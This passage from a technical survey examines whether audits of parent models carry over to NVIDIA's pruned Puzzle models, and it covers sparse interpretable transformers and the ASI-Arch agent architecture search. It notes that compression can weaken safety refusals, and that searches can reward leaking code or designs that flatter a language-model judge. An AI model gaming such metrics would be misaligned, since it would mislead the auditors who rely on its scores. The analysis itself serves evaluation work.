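NVIDIA has since applied the method to larger models and other kinds of layer. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes MiniPuzzle, a simplified version that gives every layer the same design, and reports that it needs roughly a 300th of the training data required to train the smaller model from scratch. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) covers a child of Llama-3.1-405B. In that model, the search removed attention from several consecutive layers, leaving feed-forward parts next to each other. NVIDIA then merged these to shorten the sequence of steps.

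*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon et al., 2026) applies architecture search to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Each layer of that model has 128 small feed-forward networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The search removed a quarter of the experts, mostly from later layers. Eighteen of the model's attention layers could read the whole text, and the search limited 8 of them to the most recent 8,192 tokens.

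Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) describe the latest of these models in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*. Because the divergences from separate changes don't sum to the divergence from making them together, they pruned in three rounds, and after each round they distilled the model and scored the remaining options again. This raised the average score by 0.57 points over pruning in one step, a small gain measured in a single comparison. The parent uses 22 experts per token in every expert layer, while the child uses between 4 and 18.

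| Child | Parent | Parameters | Speed | Average score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-47B (2025) | Nemotron-H-56B | 47 billion | 1.2 times | 99.9% |
| Nemotron-Ultra-253B (2025) | Llama-3.1-405B | 253 billion | 1.5 times (target) | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B (February 2026) | gpt-oss-120B | 88 billion | 1.22 to 1.63 times | 100.8% |
| Puzzle-75B-A9B (July 2026) | Nemotron-3-Super | 75 billion | 2.03 times | 98.3% |

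Each average covers a different set of benchmarks, so the last column can't be used to rank the models. The averages also hide large changes on individual benchmarks. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B rose from 45.8 to 56.0 on RULER but fell from 46.8 to 40.8 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents that the researchers had used to decide which attention layers to limit. The model also produces longer answers than its parent model, 1.57 times as long at the medium setting, which offsets part of the speed gain.

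### Why a parent's audit might carry over

The best reason to rely on the parent's audit is that every stage of Puzzle favors similarity to the parent. Distillation copies the parent's parts, the search chooses the replacements that change the parent's predictions least, and the final training matches the child's predictions to the parent's again. For Nemotron-51B, this final training cut the average divergence from 0.19 to 0.08. In a blind comparison on 169 prompts, NVIDIA's annotators, three per prompt, rated the parent and child about equally.

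This is a good reason to expect the child to inherit the parent's faults. If an audit found that Llama gave bad medical advice on some topic, an auditor should look for the same fault in Nemotron-51B first. A clean audit of Llama is a weaker reason to trust Nemotron-51B, because the child can fail in ways the parent didn't, as it did on long texts.

Training after the search can also make the child behave less like its parent. Before NVIDIA trained Nemotron-49B on human preferences, it scored 65.8 on Arena Hard, a test of answers to difficult requests, while its parent scored 71.7. This training used only 25 million tokens and raised the child's score to 82.1, which shows how far a short final stage can shift a model's behaviour.

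### Equal scores and changed answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressing a model often changed at least 5% of its answers while changing its accuracy by 2% or less. The paper called the changed answers "flips".

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Most of the comparisons involve quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits and leaves every layer in place, so the ratio may differ for Puzzle. If the same ratio held, Nemotron-51B's loss of 1.5 points on MMLU would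 mean that about 7% of its answers had changed between right and wrong.

Some of these changes come from near-ties. A language model gives each possible next token a score and, at its most predictable setting, picks the highest. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) treats compression as adding a random error with standard deviation σ to each score. The pick changes when the errors are large enough to close the gap between the top two. For small errors,

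share of picks that change ≈ ρσ/√π

where ρ is the density of gaps near zero. If 1% of picks have a gap below 0.1, ρ is about 0.1, and a σ of 0.3 changes 1.7% of picks. The divergence is then at most about σ²/2, or 0.045. Halving σ halves the changed picks but cuts the divergence to a quarter.

Divergence therefore falls faster than the number of changed answers. If Nemotron-51B's errors followed this error model, cutting the divergence from 0.19 to 0.08 would have prevented only about a third of the changed answers. The error model is a fair approximation, since random errors changed about 14% more answers than real compression did at the same divergence. Auditors can also use it to save effort, because the prompts most worth retesting are those on which the parent's top two options were close.

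To show that two models are equivalent, a developer has to say how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Singh gives the number of test questions needed as

n = 6.18 × p/m²

where p is the share of questions on which only one of the two models is right, m is the permitted difference in accuracy, and the test should succeed 80% of the time if there is no true difference. With p at 12%, the median in his data, and m at 2 points, a developer needs 1,855 questions. Singh also audited 16 claims of equivalence from papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None had stated a permitted difference in advance, and none had released the individual answers behind the claim.

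### Refusals after compression

Refusals may be especially sensitive to compression, because whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. If the model is almost equally likely to start with a refusal or a full reply, the small changes introduced by compression can turn one into the other.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four small models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They tested safety with 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones, and averaged the share of unsafe prompts refused with the share of harmless prompts answered. A model that never refused would score 0.5. A small Llama model's score fell from 0.83 to about 0.62 after it lost 2 of its 16 layers. The four models kept between 29% and 64% of their original margin above 0.5. Scores for mathematics and for calling outside software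 fell much further, to at most 7% of their original values.

These figures were measured before any retraining, with a crude test that counts a response as a refusal only if one of 27 phrases appears near its start, so a damaged model that writes nonsense counts as answering. Dhoka and colleagues then briefly retrained the models on examples written by the original models, including answers to harmful prompts. How much the models recovered depended on which examples were used, how long the training lasted, and which layers were allowed to change. By Singh's formula, even if a child model and its parent disagreed on just 12% of prompts, a test with 100 unsafe prompts could confirm that their refusal rates match only to within about 9 percentage points.

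Puzzle is less disruptive, since it selects each replacement carefully and retrains the model on billions of tokens. But the training data for Nemotron-51B was mainly source code, encyclopedia articles, books, news and websites, where harmful requests are probably rare. If one token in 10,000 belonged to an answer to such a request, a very large divergence of 5 between parent and child on those tokens would add only 0.0005 to the average. Training to reduce the average divergence therefore does little to make the child match the parent's refusals exactly.

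Compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes weights linked to unsafe answers. Without further training, the pruned model assigned higher probability to refusal phrases and lower probability to the opening words of unsafe answers. Whether refusals get stronger or weaker depends on what a developer removes and which examples guide the choice. To separate these effects, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) set up a comparison between pruning guided by harmful instructions and pruning guided by ordinary ones. An auditor could ask for the same comparison between two models derived from one parent model.

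### What NVIDIA tested again

For Nemotron-51B, NVIDIA repeated tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, summarising, truthfulness, conversation and long texts, along with the blind comparison. For gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, it tested knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, instruction following and long texts. Its tests for Puzzle-75B-A9B covered more areas, adding translation and agentic tasks such as fixing software or serving airline customers.

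None of the three main comparisons includes a test of refusals or social bias, so the results don't show whether a child model refuses what its parent refused. NVIDIA may have run such tests separately. The search could in principle take refusals into account, because a developer can score replacements on any test, as the researchers did with half of MMLU.

NVIDIA has released the weights of the child models, and their Llama and gpt-oss parents are also public. An outsider can therefore give a parent and its child the same prompts and compare their answers one by one, which takes far less compute than repeating the search.

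### Cheap inference and uneven layers

Puzzle rewards simplicity only in the sense of running fast and using little memory on a particular machine. The program has no limit on the number of parameters, which falls only because smaller parts are faster and take less memory. On a GPU with little memory that serves one user at a time, Puzzle mostly narrows feed-forward parts. With many users at once, stored keys and values take up more memory, so cutting attention saves more. NVIDIA presents this as an advantage because one library of replacements can supply a different child model for each kind of hardware, but each child model could need its own audit.

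Programmers often assume that a model's layers are all alike. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's program for running language models, required every attention layer to have the same number of key-value sets, and NVIDIA had to change it before Nemotron-51B would run properly. An interpretability tool built on the same assumption would fail on a layer with no attention or read the wrong values. Programmers can fix this fairly easily. It is harder to correct a method that compares attention heads across layers or treats each layer as an equal step, since a layer in an uneven model may do little because the search shrank it.

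Some of the changes help an examiner. A layer without attention can't move information between tokens, so the examiner can rule it out when tracing how one word affected another. An attention layer limited to 8,192 tokens can't directly read anything further back. Puzzle also keeps the size of each layer's inputs and outputs. In the 2024 models, each child layer replaces one parent layer, so the examiner can compare the activations of parent and child layer by layer. Merging feed-forward parts, as in the child of Llama-405B, removes this one-to-one match.

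But the parts that remain are no easier to read than before. A feed-forward part at half its width still has thousands of units, and distillation may have given the survivors work that the missing ones used to do. (Training a transformer with few connections from the start aims at readability directly.)

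## Transformers trained with few connections

A transformer with few connections is easier to analyze than an ordinary one of similar ability. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with nearly all weights equal to zero. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform a simple task. On average, this part was about 16 times smaller than in a dense model (one with ordinary connections) that predicted text equally well.

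The researchers fix the depth, the width and the number of connections, and training determines which connections survive. This isn't a search over candidate architectures, because no program proposes structures and scores them. The work is still the most direct evidence on how connectivity affects interpretability in language models.

### How training selects the connections

Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. Every attention part and feed-forward part reads from this list and adds its results to it. In a dense model, each neuron (a unit in a feed-forward part) reads from and writes to all the channels. In the sparsest of these models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron connects to only a few channels.

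In each training step, the program first adjusts every weight in the usual way, including those at zero. Then, in each matrix of weights, it keeps those farthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep three weights and its entries after an adjustment are 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, the program keeps the first three. A weight at zero can return if a later adjustment moves it farther from zero than one of the weights the program would otherwise keep.

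Training starts with all weights allowed, and the number allowed falls steadily over the first half of the run. The program keeps a few smaller weights where a neuron would otherwise have fewer than four, because neurons with hardly any connections tend to stop working. It also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer. The training data was up to 35 billion tokens of Python code written by other language models.

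### Finding and testing a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string.

A circuit here is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where part of a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the token's list of numbers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another gives three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges.

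To find the circuit for a task, the program gives every node a switch. Switching a node off freezes its value at its average over ordinary training text, which is called mean ablation. The program leaves the model's weights alone and trains the switches to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c is a penalty that the researchers tune separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. They kept the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.15, or 86%.

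Ablation then tests whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the task. It is sufficient if the model still performs the task with everything outside the circuit frozen, and necessary if performance collapses when only the circuit is frozen. The circuits in the sparse models passed both tests.

A common alternative to mean ablation copies values between two prompts that need different answers, but it can miss part of a circuit. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them has no effect on the nodes that track the name.

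### The circuit that closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the token that opens the string. One has a positive activation for either kind of quotation mark, while the other's is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

A later attention head uses these two signals to choose the closing mark. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, converts the results into attention weights with a softmax, and uses those weights to sum the tokens' values. In this head, the query is nearly constant, the key is the signal that detects any quotation mark, and the value is the signal that distinguishes the two kinds.

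Suppose the opening mark scores 5 and each of 20 other tokens scores 0. The opening mark then gets e^5/(e^5 + 20) = 88% of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88. This output raises the probability of the matching mark.

This circuit's two central neurons and two central attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An examiner might therefore find it by following connections, without first choosing a task. The other circuits that Gao and colleagues studied closely are more entangled. For example, the main channels of a circuit that tracks a variable's type have 100 edges. The researchers explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

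### A circuit that predicted a failure

The best evidence that a circuit describes the real model comes from a task about nested lists. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

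Averaging is a poor way to count. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, while a flat list of the same length with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should misclassify it as flat.

Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists. So do dense models of similar ability. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. The circuit had therefore predicted failures on inputs unlike those used to find it. (The evolved network for a^n b^n has no such fault, because it keeps an exact count.)

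### The frontier between capability and interpretability

Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicts its training text, and interpretability by the number of edges in its circuits, averaged over the 20 tasks. They changed the number of nonzero weights, the width and the amount of training:

| Change | Text prediction | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Worse | Smaller |
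| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

Training a transformer with fewer connections trades capability for interpretability. Making the model wider improves this tradeoff, because a wider model has more places to put the same number of connections and each neuron needs fewer of them.

A wider model has smaller circuits but a longer description, because the description has to record where each nonzero weight is. Specifying one position among a million takes about 20 bits, and one among 16 million takes about 24.

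Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. GPUs are fastest when they multiply whole blocks of numbers. On NVIDIA's H100, the hardware for block multiplication performs about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip, and models with scattered nonzero weights can't use that hardware efficiently. Better software would narrow the efficiency gap, but Gao and colleagues expect sparse models to remain too inefficient to reach the level of the leading models.

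### Whether pruning finds the real mechanism

A small circuit can pass an ablation test and still misrepresent how the model works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several didn't match what the full model was doing.

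One test used a rule that no model would have learned from stories: the right answer was "is" after a sentence opening about a boy, such as "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after one about a girl. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore build a mechanism that the model had not learned, just by switching off selected nodes.

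Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the prompts used for pruning, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and got nearly every same-gender prompt wrong.

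Individual nodes also changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. This may be partly because the model rescales its activations before the output. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever signal remains. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits larger. It improved their behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model and worsened it in another.

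These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Drori set discarded nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With average values, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. That test replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs, and swaps values that are supposed to mean the same thing.

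A reply to Drori's post proposed a harder test, in which an adversary picks which discarded nodes to switch off and which to leave running. A circuit that depends on a convenient combination of frozen nodes would fail this test. An auditor who receives a circuit from a developer should at least try it on inputs that the developer didn't use for pruning.

### Explaining weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task at all. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

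recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Removing the weight raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two words recovered all of the difference, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the difference and restoring it elsewhere recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half the text, which excluded rules too broad to be informative.

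The rates below count only rules that held up reliably across ten pieces of text that the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a public dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both were trained on the same stories. The rates depend on which language model writes the rules, and one looser measure changed by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

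Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule for when they matter. The rules can describe only nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that matters whenever the text is inside an open string. An examiner also needs to know more about what a weight computes than when it matters.

### Limiting activity instead of connections

A model can also be sparse in its activity. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward part respond to each token. They did not limit the number of connections.

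The interpretability test had a language model describe what made a neuron active, then use only that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%. A dense model of the same width scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from the limit on activity.

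The circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95% of the full model's probability for the next word, with a median of 12. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas OpenAI's circuits have to work for a whole task, so the sizes aren't comparable.

Limiting the number of active neurons may take fewer resources than limiting connections. According to a trend Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their 35 models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 would require a feed-forward part about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. But when every neuron keeps all its connections, an examiner can't rule out an influence by finding that a connection is missing.

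### Bridges to a dense model

Developers deploy dense models, so auditors usually need to know about those models rather than sparse ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before each attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

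Training adds three aims to the usual one of predicting text:

- The encoder and decoder should reproduce the other model's activations accurately.
- If computation starts in the dense model and crosses to the sparse one, the final predictions should match the dense model's.
- If it starts in the sparse model and crosses to the dense one, they should match too.

Four layers have eight such parts, and each can be dense or sparse, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible combinations. Training covers only the combinations that switch between dense and sparse once.

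The researchers tried two interventions on a four-layer dense model. In one, they gave the sparse and dense models code containing a double-quoted string. They found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, calculated how its value would change for a single mark, and used the bridge to apply that change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The other intervention, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

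These interventions show that a person can find a meaningful control in the sparse model and use it on the dense one. They don't show that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps, since the bridges are trained to make the two models' activations and predictions agree. The researchers chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

Some other evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. They predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different seeds, and both show the long-list failure. But similar mistakes can come from different mechanisms. When Korznikov and colleagues distilled one of their sparse feed-forward parts into a dense one, each dense neuron combined the work of about 150 sparse neurons. An explanation of one sparse neuron would therefore correspond to a small share of many dense ones.

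A separate sparse model may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description of a computation as sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into simpler features. They trace circuits directly in those neurons, so they don't have to show that a second model resembles the first.

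### Larger models and harder behaviour

Each of OpenAI's 20 tasks is a choice between two short continuations of code. In a comment on Gao's 2025 announcement of the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be very large, perhaps too large for people to read without automated help. They also acknowledge that some abilities may have no simple description.

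Model size is a problem even on simple tasks. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a thousandth of the number in Nemotron-51B. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same judgement. This judgement is based on Gao and colleagues' OpenAI paper, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it suggests that nobody had clearly overcome the limit by the time of the survey.

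OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) does not guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems. For the dense models that people use, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of prompts, such as those that test refusals or deception. This would take much less work than explaining everything a model does. But an auditor would have to know which behaviour to look for, and could miss a mechanism that acts only on other prompts.

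## Language-model agents that design architectures

A language model can write a new architecture as a program instead of choosing one from a fixed list. In ASI-Arch, a system first posted in July 2025, agents (language models that can use tools, such as editing files and running code) wrote 1,773 architectures this way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) count 105 of these designs as state of the art in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, the revised account of the system. The agents also wrote a reason for every design, so an auditor has far more to read than after an ordinary search. But the reasons are weak evidence of why a design works, and the measured gains are small.

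The agents worked on linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons and one of 10,000 takes about 50 million. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a fixed-size memory, a grid of numbers that the model updates at each token, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The agents started from DeltaNet, a human design from 2021 that corrects its memory instead of simply adding to it. If the memory returns 3 for some key and the new value is 5, DeltaNet adds some or all of the difference of 2.

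### How ASI-Arch works

ASI-Arch repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the ten highest-scoring designs and four further examples from the next forty. An agent called the researcher rewrites the parent's attention layer and explains the change.
2. The engineer trains the new model and tests it. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error message and repairs it.
3. The analyzer compares the results with those of the parent and of other designs from the same parent, and writes a report on what seems to have helped or hurt.
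4. A shared memory stores all of this. It also holds about 150 notes on some 100 papers about linear attention, and the program passes the three notes that best match the design's weaknesses to the researcher.

Before any training, one language model rejects proposals whose explanations closely resemble earlier ones, and another reviews the code.

In outline this is a genetic algorithm, but the researcher can rewrite a whole layer, whereas a mutation in the search for networks that count a's and b's changed only one connection or one number. A reader therefore can't tell how much of a design changed just by knowing its parent.

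Xu and colleagues present the lack of a fixed search space as the main advance over earlier searches. The agents must still keep the model's basic dimensions and may not bring back the heavy computation of ordinary attention. But nobody can list the designs that fit these limits or draw one at random, so an outsider can't compare the winning designs with the average random architecture. The same comparison showed how little many image-network searches had contributed.

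### A language model as judge

The search ranks designs by

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge]

Δloss and Δbenchmark are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in test scores, and σ is the sigmoid, so neither improvement can add more than 1. The last term comes from a language model, which gives the design a rating from 1 to 10 based on its complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. DeltaNet is fixed at 5 and its human-designed successor, Gated DeltaNet, at 10. A rating of s becomes (s − 1)/9.

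The judge's score counts for more as the search goes on, because the sigmoid flattens. Suppose the sigmoid gives 0.50 for no improvement, 0.73 for an improvement of 2%, 0.95 for 6% and 0.98 for 8%. Early on, a gain of 2% adds 0.23 to the sum in brackets, about twice the 0.11 added by one extra point from the judge. Later, going from 6% to 8% adds only 0.03, while a point from the judge still adds 0.11.

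Xu and colleagues intended this so that no single measurement would dominate. After about 900 designs, fitness rose more slowly, although loss and test scores kept improving. The judge's ratings also rose throughout the run, which the researchers take as a sign of more refined designs. But a search that selects for high ratings will raise them whether or not the designs get better, for example by favouring code with persuasive comments. The researchers report no human ratings of early and late designs, which could help distinguish between the two explanations.

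An auditor would need the judge's instructions, its exact model version, and every rating, because a different judge might have picked different parents and led to a different winner.

### From 1,773 designs to five

| Stage | Model size | Training text | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | 20 million parameters | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 |
| Passed the first filter | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,350 |
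| Second test | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 |
| Counted as successes | 340 million | 1 billion | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

To pass the first filter, a design had to beat DeltaNet on the measurements and in the judge's opinion. Three-quarters of the designs passed, so the filter was not strict.

The small models' test scores are also hard to interpret. DeltaNet averaged 36.2% over seven tests at this size. It scored 36.4% on one of them, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. Answering no every time would score about 38%, and answering yes every time about 62%. A design that switched from answering no to always answering yes would therefore gain about 26 points on BoolQ and 3.7 on the average, without being any better at telling which answer is right. The largest gain over Gated DeltaNet among the 105 successes was 4.1 points. An auditor with each small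 model's BoolQ score could check whether any design gained this way.

In the most prominent cases, performance at 20 million parameters was also a poor predictor of performance at 340 million. The design with the highest average at 20 million, 40.7%, reached 43.4% at 340 million. The best design at 340 million averaged 44.6% at that size but had scored only 37.0% at 20 million.

At 340 million parameters, all 105 successes had a lower training loss and a higher average score than Gated DeltaNet. Some share a name and have similar structures, including three called AdaptiveFusionNet, so they are not 105 separate ideas.

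The number of successes grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. *ASI-Arch*, a team member's project page, reports 106 successes and calls this relationship the first scaling law for automated scientific breakthroughs. But a search that learned nothing and succeeded at a constant rate of 6% would produce the same straight line. If the agents were getting better at research, the line should curve upwards.

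### The gain at 1.3 billion parameters

The table gives accuracy in percent and perplexity, for which lower is better. The last five models are ASI-Arch designs. The search used the eight development tests throughout, and the six new tests were added only at the end.

| Model | All 14 tests | Development tests | New tests | BoolQ | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 60.58 | 17.00 |
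| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 53.98 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 60.52 | 16.66 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 51.48 | 56.62 | 44.63 | 62.45 | 16.18 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 51.61 | 56.44 | 45.19 | 62.51 | 16.05 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 52.01 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 62.11 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 51.79 | 56.59 | 45.40 | 63.03 | 16.65 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 51.11 | 55.74 | 44.93 | 56.27 | 16.26 |

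The best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a state-space model designed by people. On average, the five designs gained 0.77 points on the development tests but only 0.29 on the new ones. Some shrinkage is normal when a search selects designs by their scores on the development tests.

Xu and colleagues report one result per model, without repeated seeds or error bars, so the size of the noise is unknown. It seems considerable judging by BoolQ, where scores range from 54.0% to 63.0%, a swing large enough to move the 14-test average by 0.65 points. Without BoolQ, Gated DeltaNet would trail DeltaNet by 0.12 points instead of 0.58, but the best design's lead would hardly change, at 0.93 points.

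Perplexity is better evidence of a real improvement because it averages over a great many predictions. All five designs had lower (better) perplexity than DeltaNet on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles.

But the comparison used the same amount of training text for every model rather than the same amount of computation. In the researchers' measurements, the five designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. They also processed prompts at little more than half its speed. In the time it took to train one of them, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have closed part of the gap.

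Independent tests of the five models are hard to find. To test whether the design rules carry over, the researchers had the system apply them to three other kinds of linear-time model at 340 million parameters. The average score rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA, which had started well behind the other two. Each gain is for one selected variant.

### Repeating the search

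Xu and colleagues ran the search twice more, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of the original OpenAI models and 120 results per run. The best designs scored 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3, where the score is the fitness before it is divided by three. The researchers also plotted the best score so far against the number of results, and the areas under the two curves differed by 0.45%. They conclude that the search's progress was not due to chance in a single run.

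The area is an insensitive measure because any two searches that find a decent design early and then stall will have nearly equal areas. The first rerun, for example, had reached 2.35 by its twentieth result and was still there at its hundredth. The reruns therefore reproduce the early course of the score, which includes the judge's opinion. They don't show whether a new search would find similar architectures or another 0.97-point gain at 1.3 billion parameters.

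A third short run, which used literature notes compiled by an AI system, reached 2.55. Its lead over the first rerun is smaller than the difference between the two reruns, so the experiment can't show which notes were better.

At 20 million parameters, the DeltaNet baseline finished training with a loss of 4.57 in the original search and 4.39 in a later comparison. That difference is as large as a typical improvement among the 105 successes, so an auditor would need to know what had changed in the setup.

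### More branches and more gates

The winning designs are more complicated than DeltaNet. They send the input through several parallel branches, some for nearby words and some for the whole text, and combine the results with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the input, that scales a branch's output. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each branch its own gate, so all of them can be fully open at once. HierGateNet first divides the input between local and global branches, then again within each group, and sets a minimum share for important branches so training can't shut them off. AdaMultiPathGateNet combines gate settings for single tokens, for attention heads and for the whole layer.

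Most candidates had parameter counts near the low end of the range, so the search did not favour larger networks, but it did favour more complex ones, with more interacting parts. The researcher agent was told to make bold changes, which could add complexity, and also to remove outdated features, which could reduce it. The judge was supposed to consider complexity, but the same rating also covered novelty.

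Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component to its origin. It labelled 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 successful designs as original, compared with 10.1% across all designs, and attributed the rest to published papers or earlier experiments. An examiner may therefore recognise each part and still struggle to understand the combination. For example, an open gate doesn't mean that a branch matters. If two branches output +2 and −2 and both gates are at 0.9, the contributions cancel.

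### Checks against leaks

A language model learns by predicting the next token. If a programming error includes that token in the model's input, the model can copy the answer, and its loss falls although it has learned nothing useful. A search that rewards low loss will favour architectures with such errors.

ASI-Arch guards against designs that leak information from later tokens to earlier ones. It stops any run with an abnormally low loss and discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. For models with 340 million parameters or more, it also changes the later tokens of a text and checks that the model's internal values for earlier tokens stay the same. For example, if a layer divides every value by an average over the whole text, changing the last word changes the average and therefore the values at the first word, which reveals the leak.

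The second check is much stronger, but it comes late. DeltaNet's loss at 20 million parameters was 4.57, so a leak that lowered the loss to 4.2 would pass the first check. If the code review also missed the leak, the design would get a high fitness score and could become a parent of many others. A design with such a leak should not be among the 105 successes, but it could waste much of the search. Neither check detects a design that the judge scores higher than it deserves.

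### Known parts and bounded spaces

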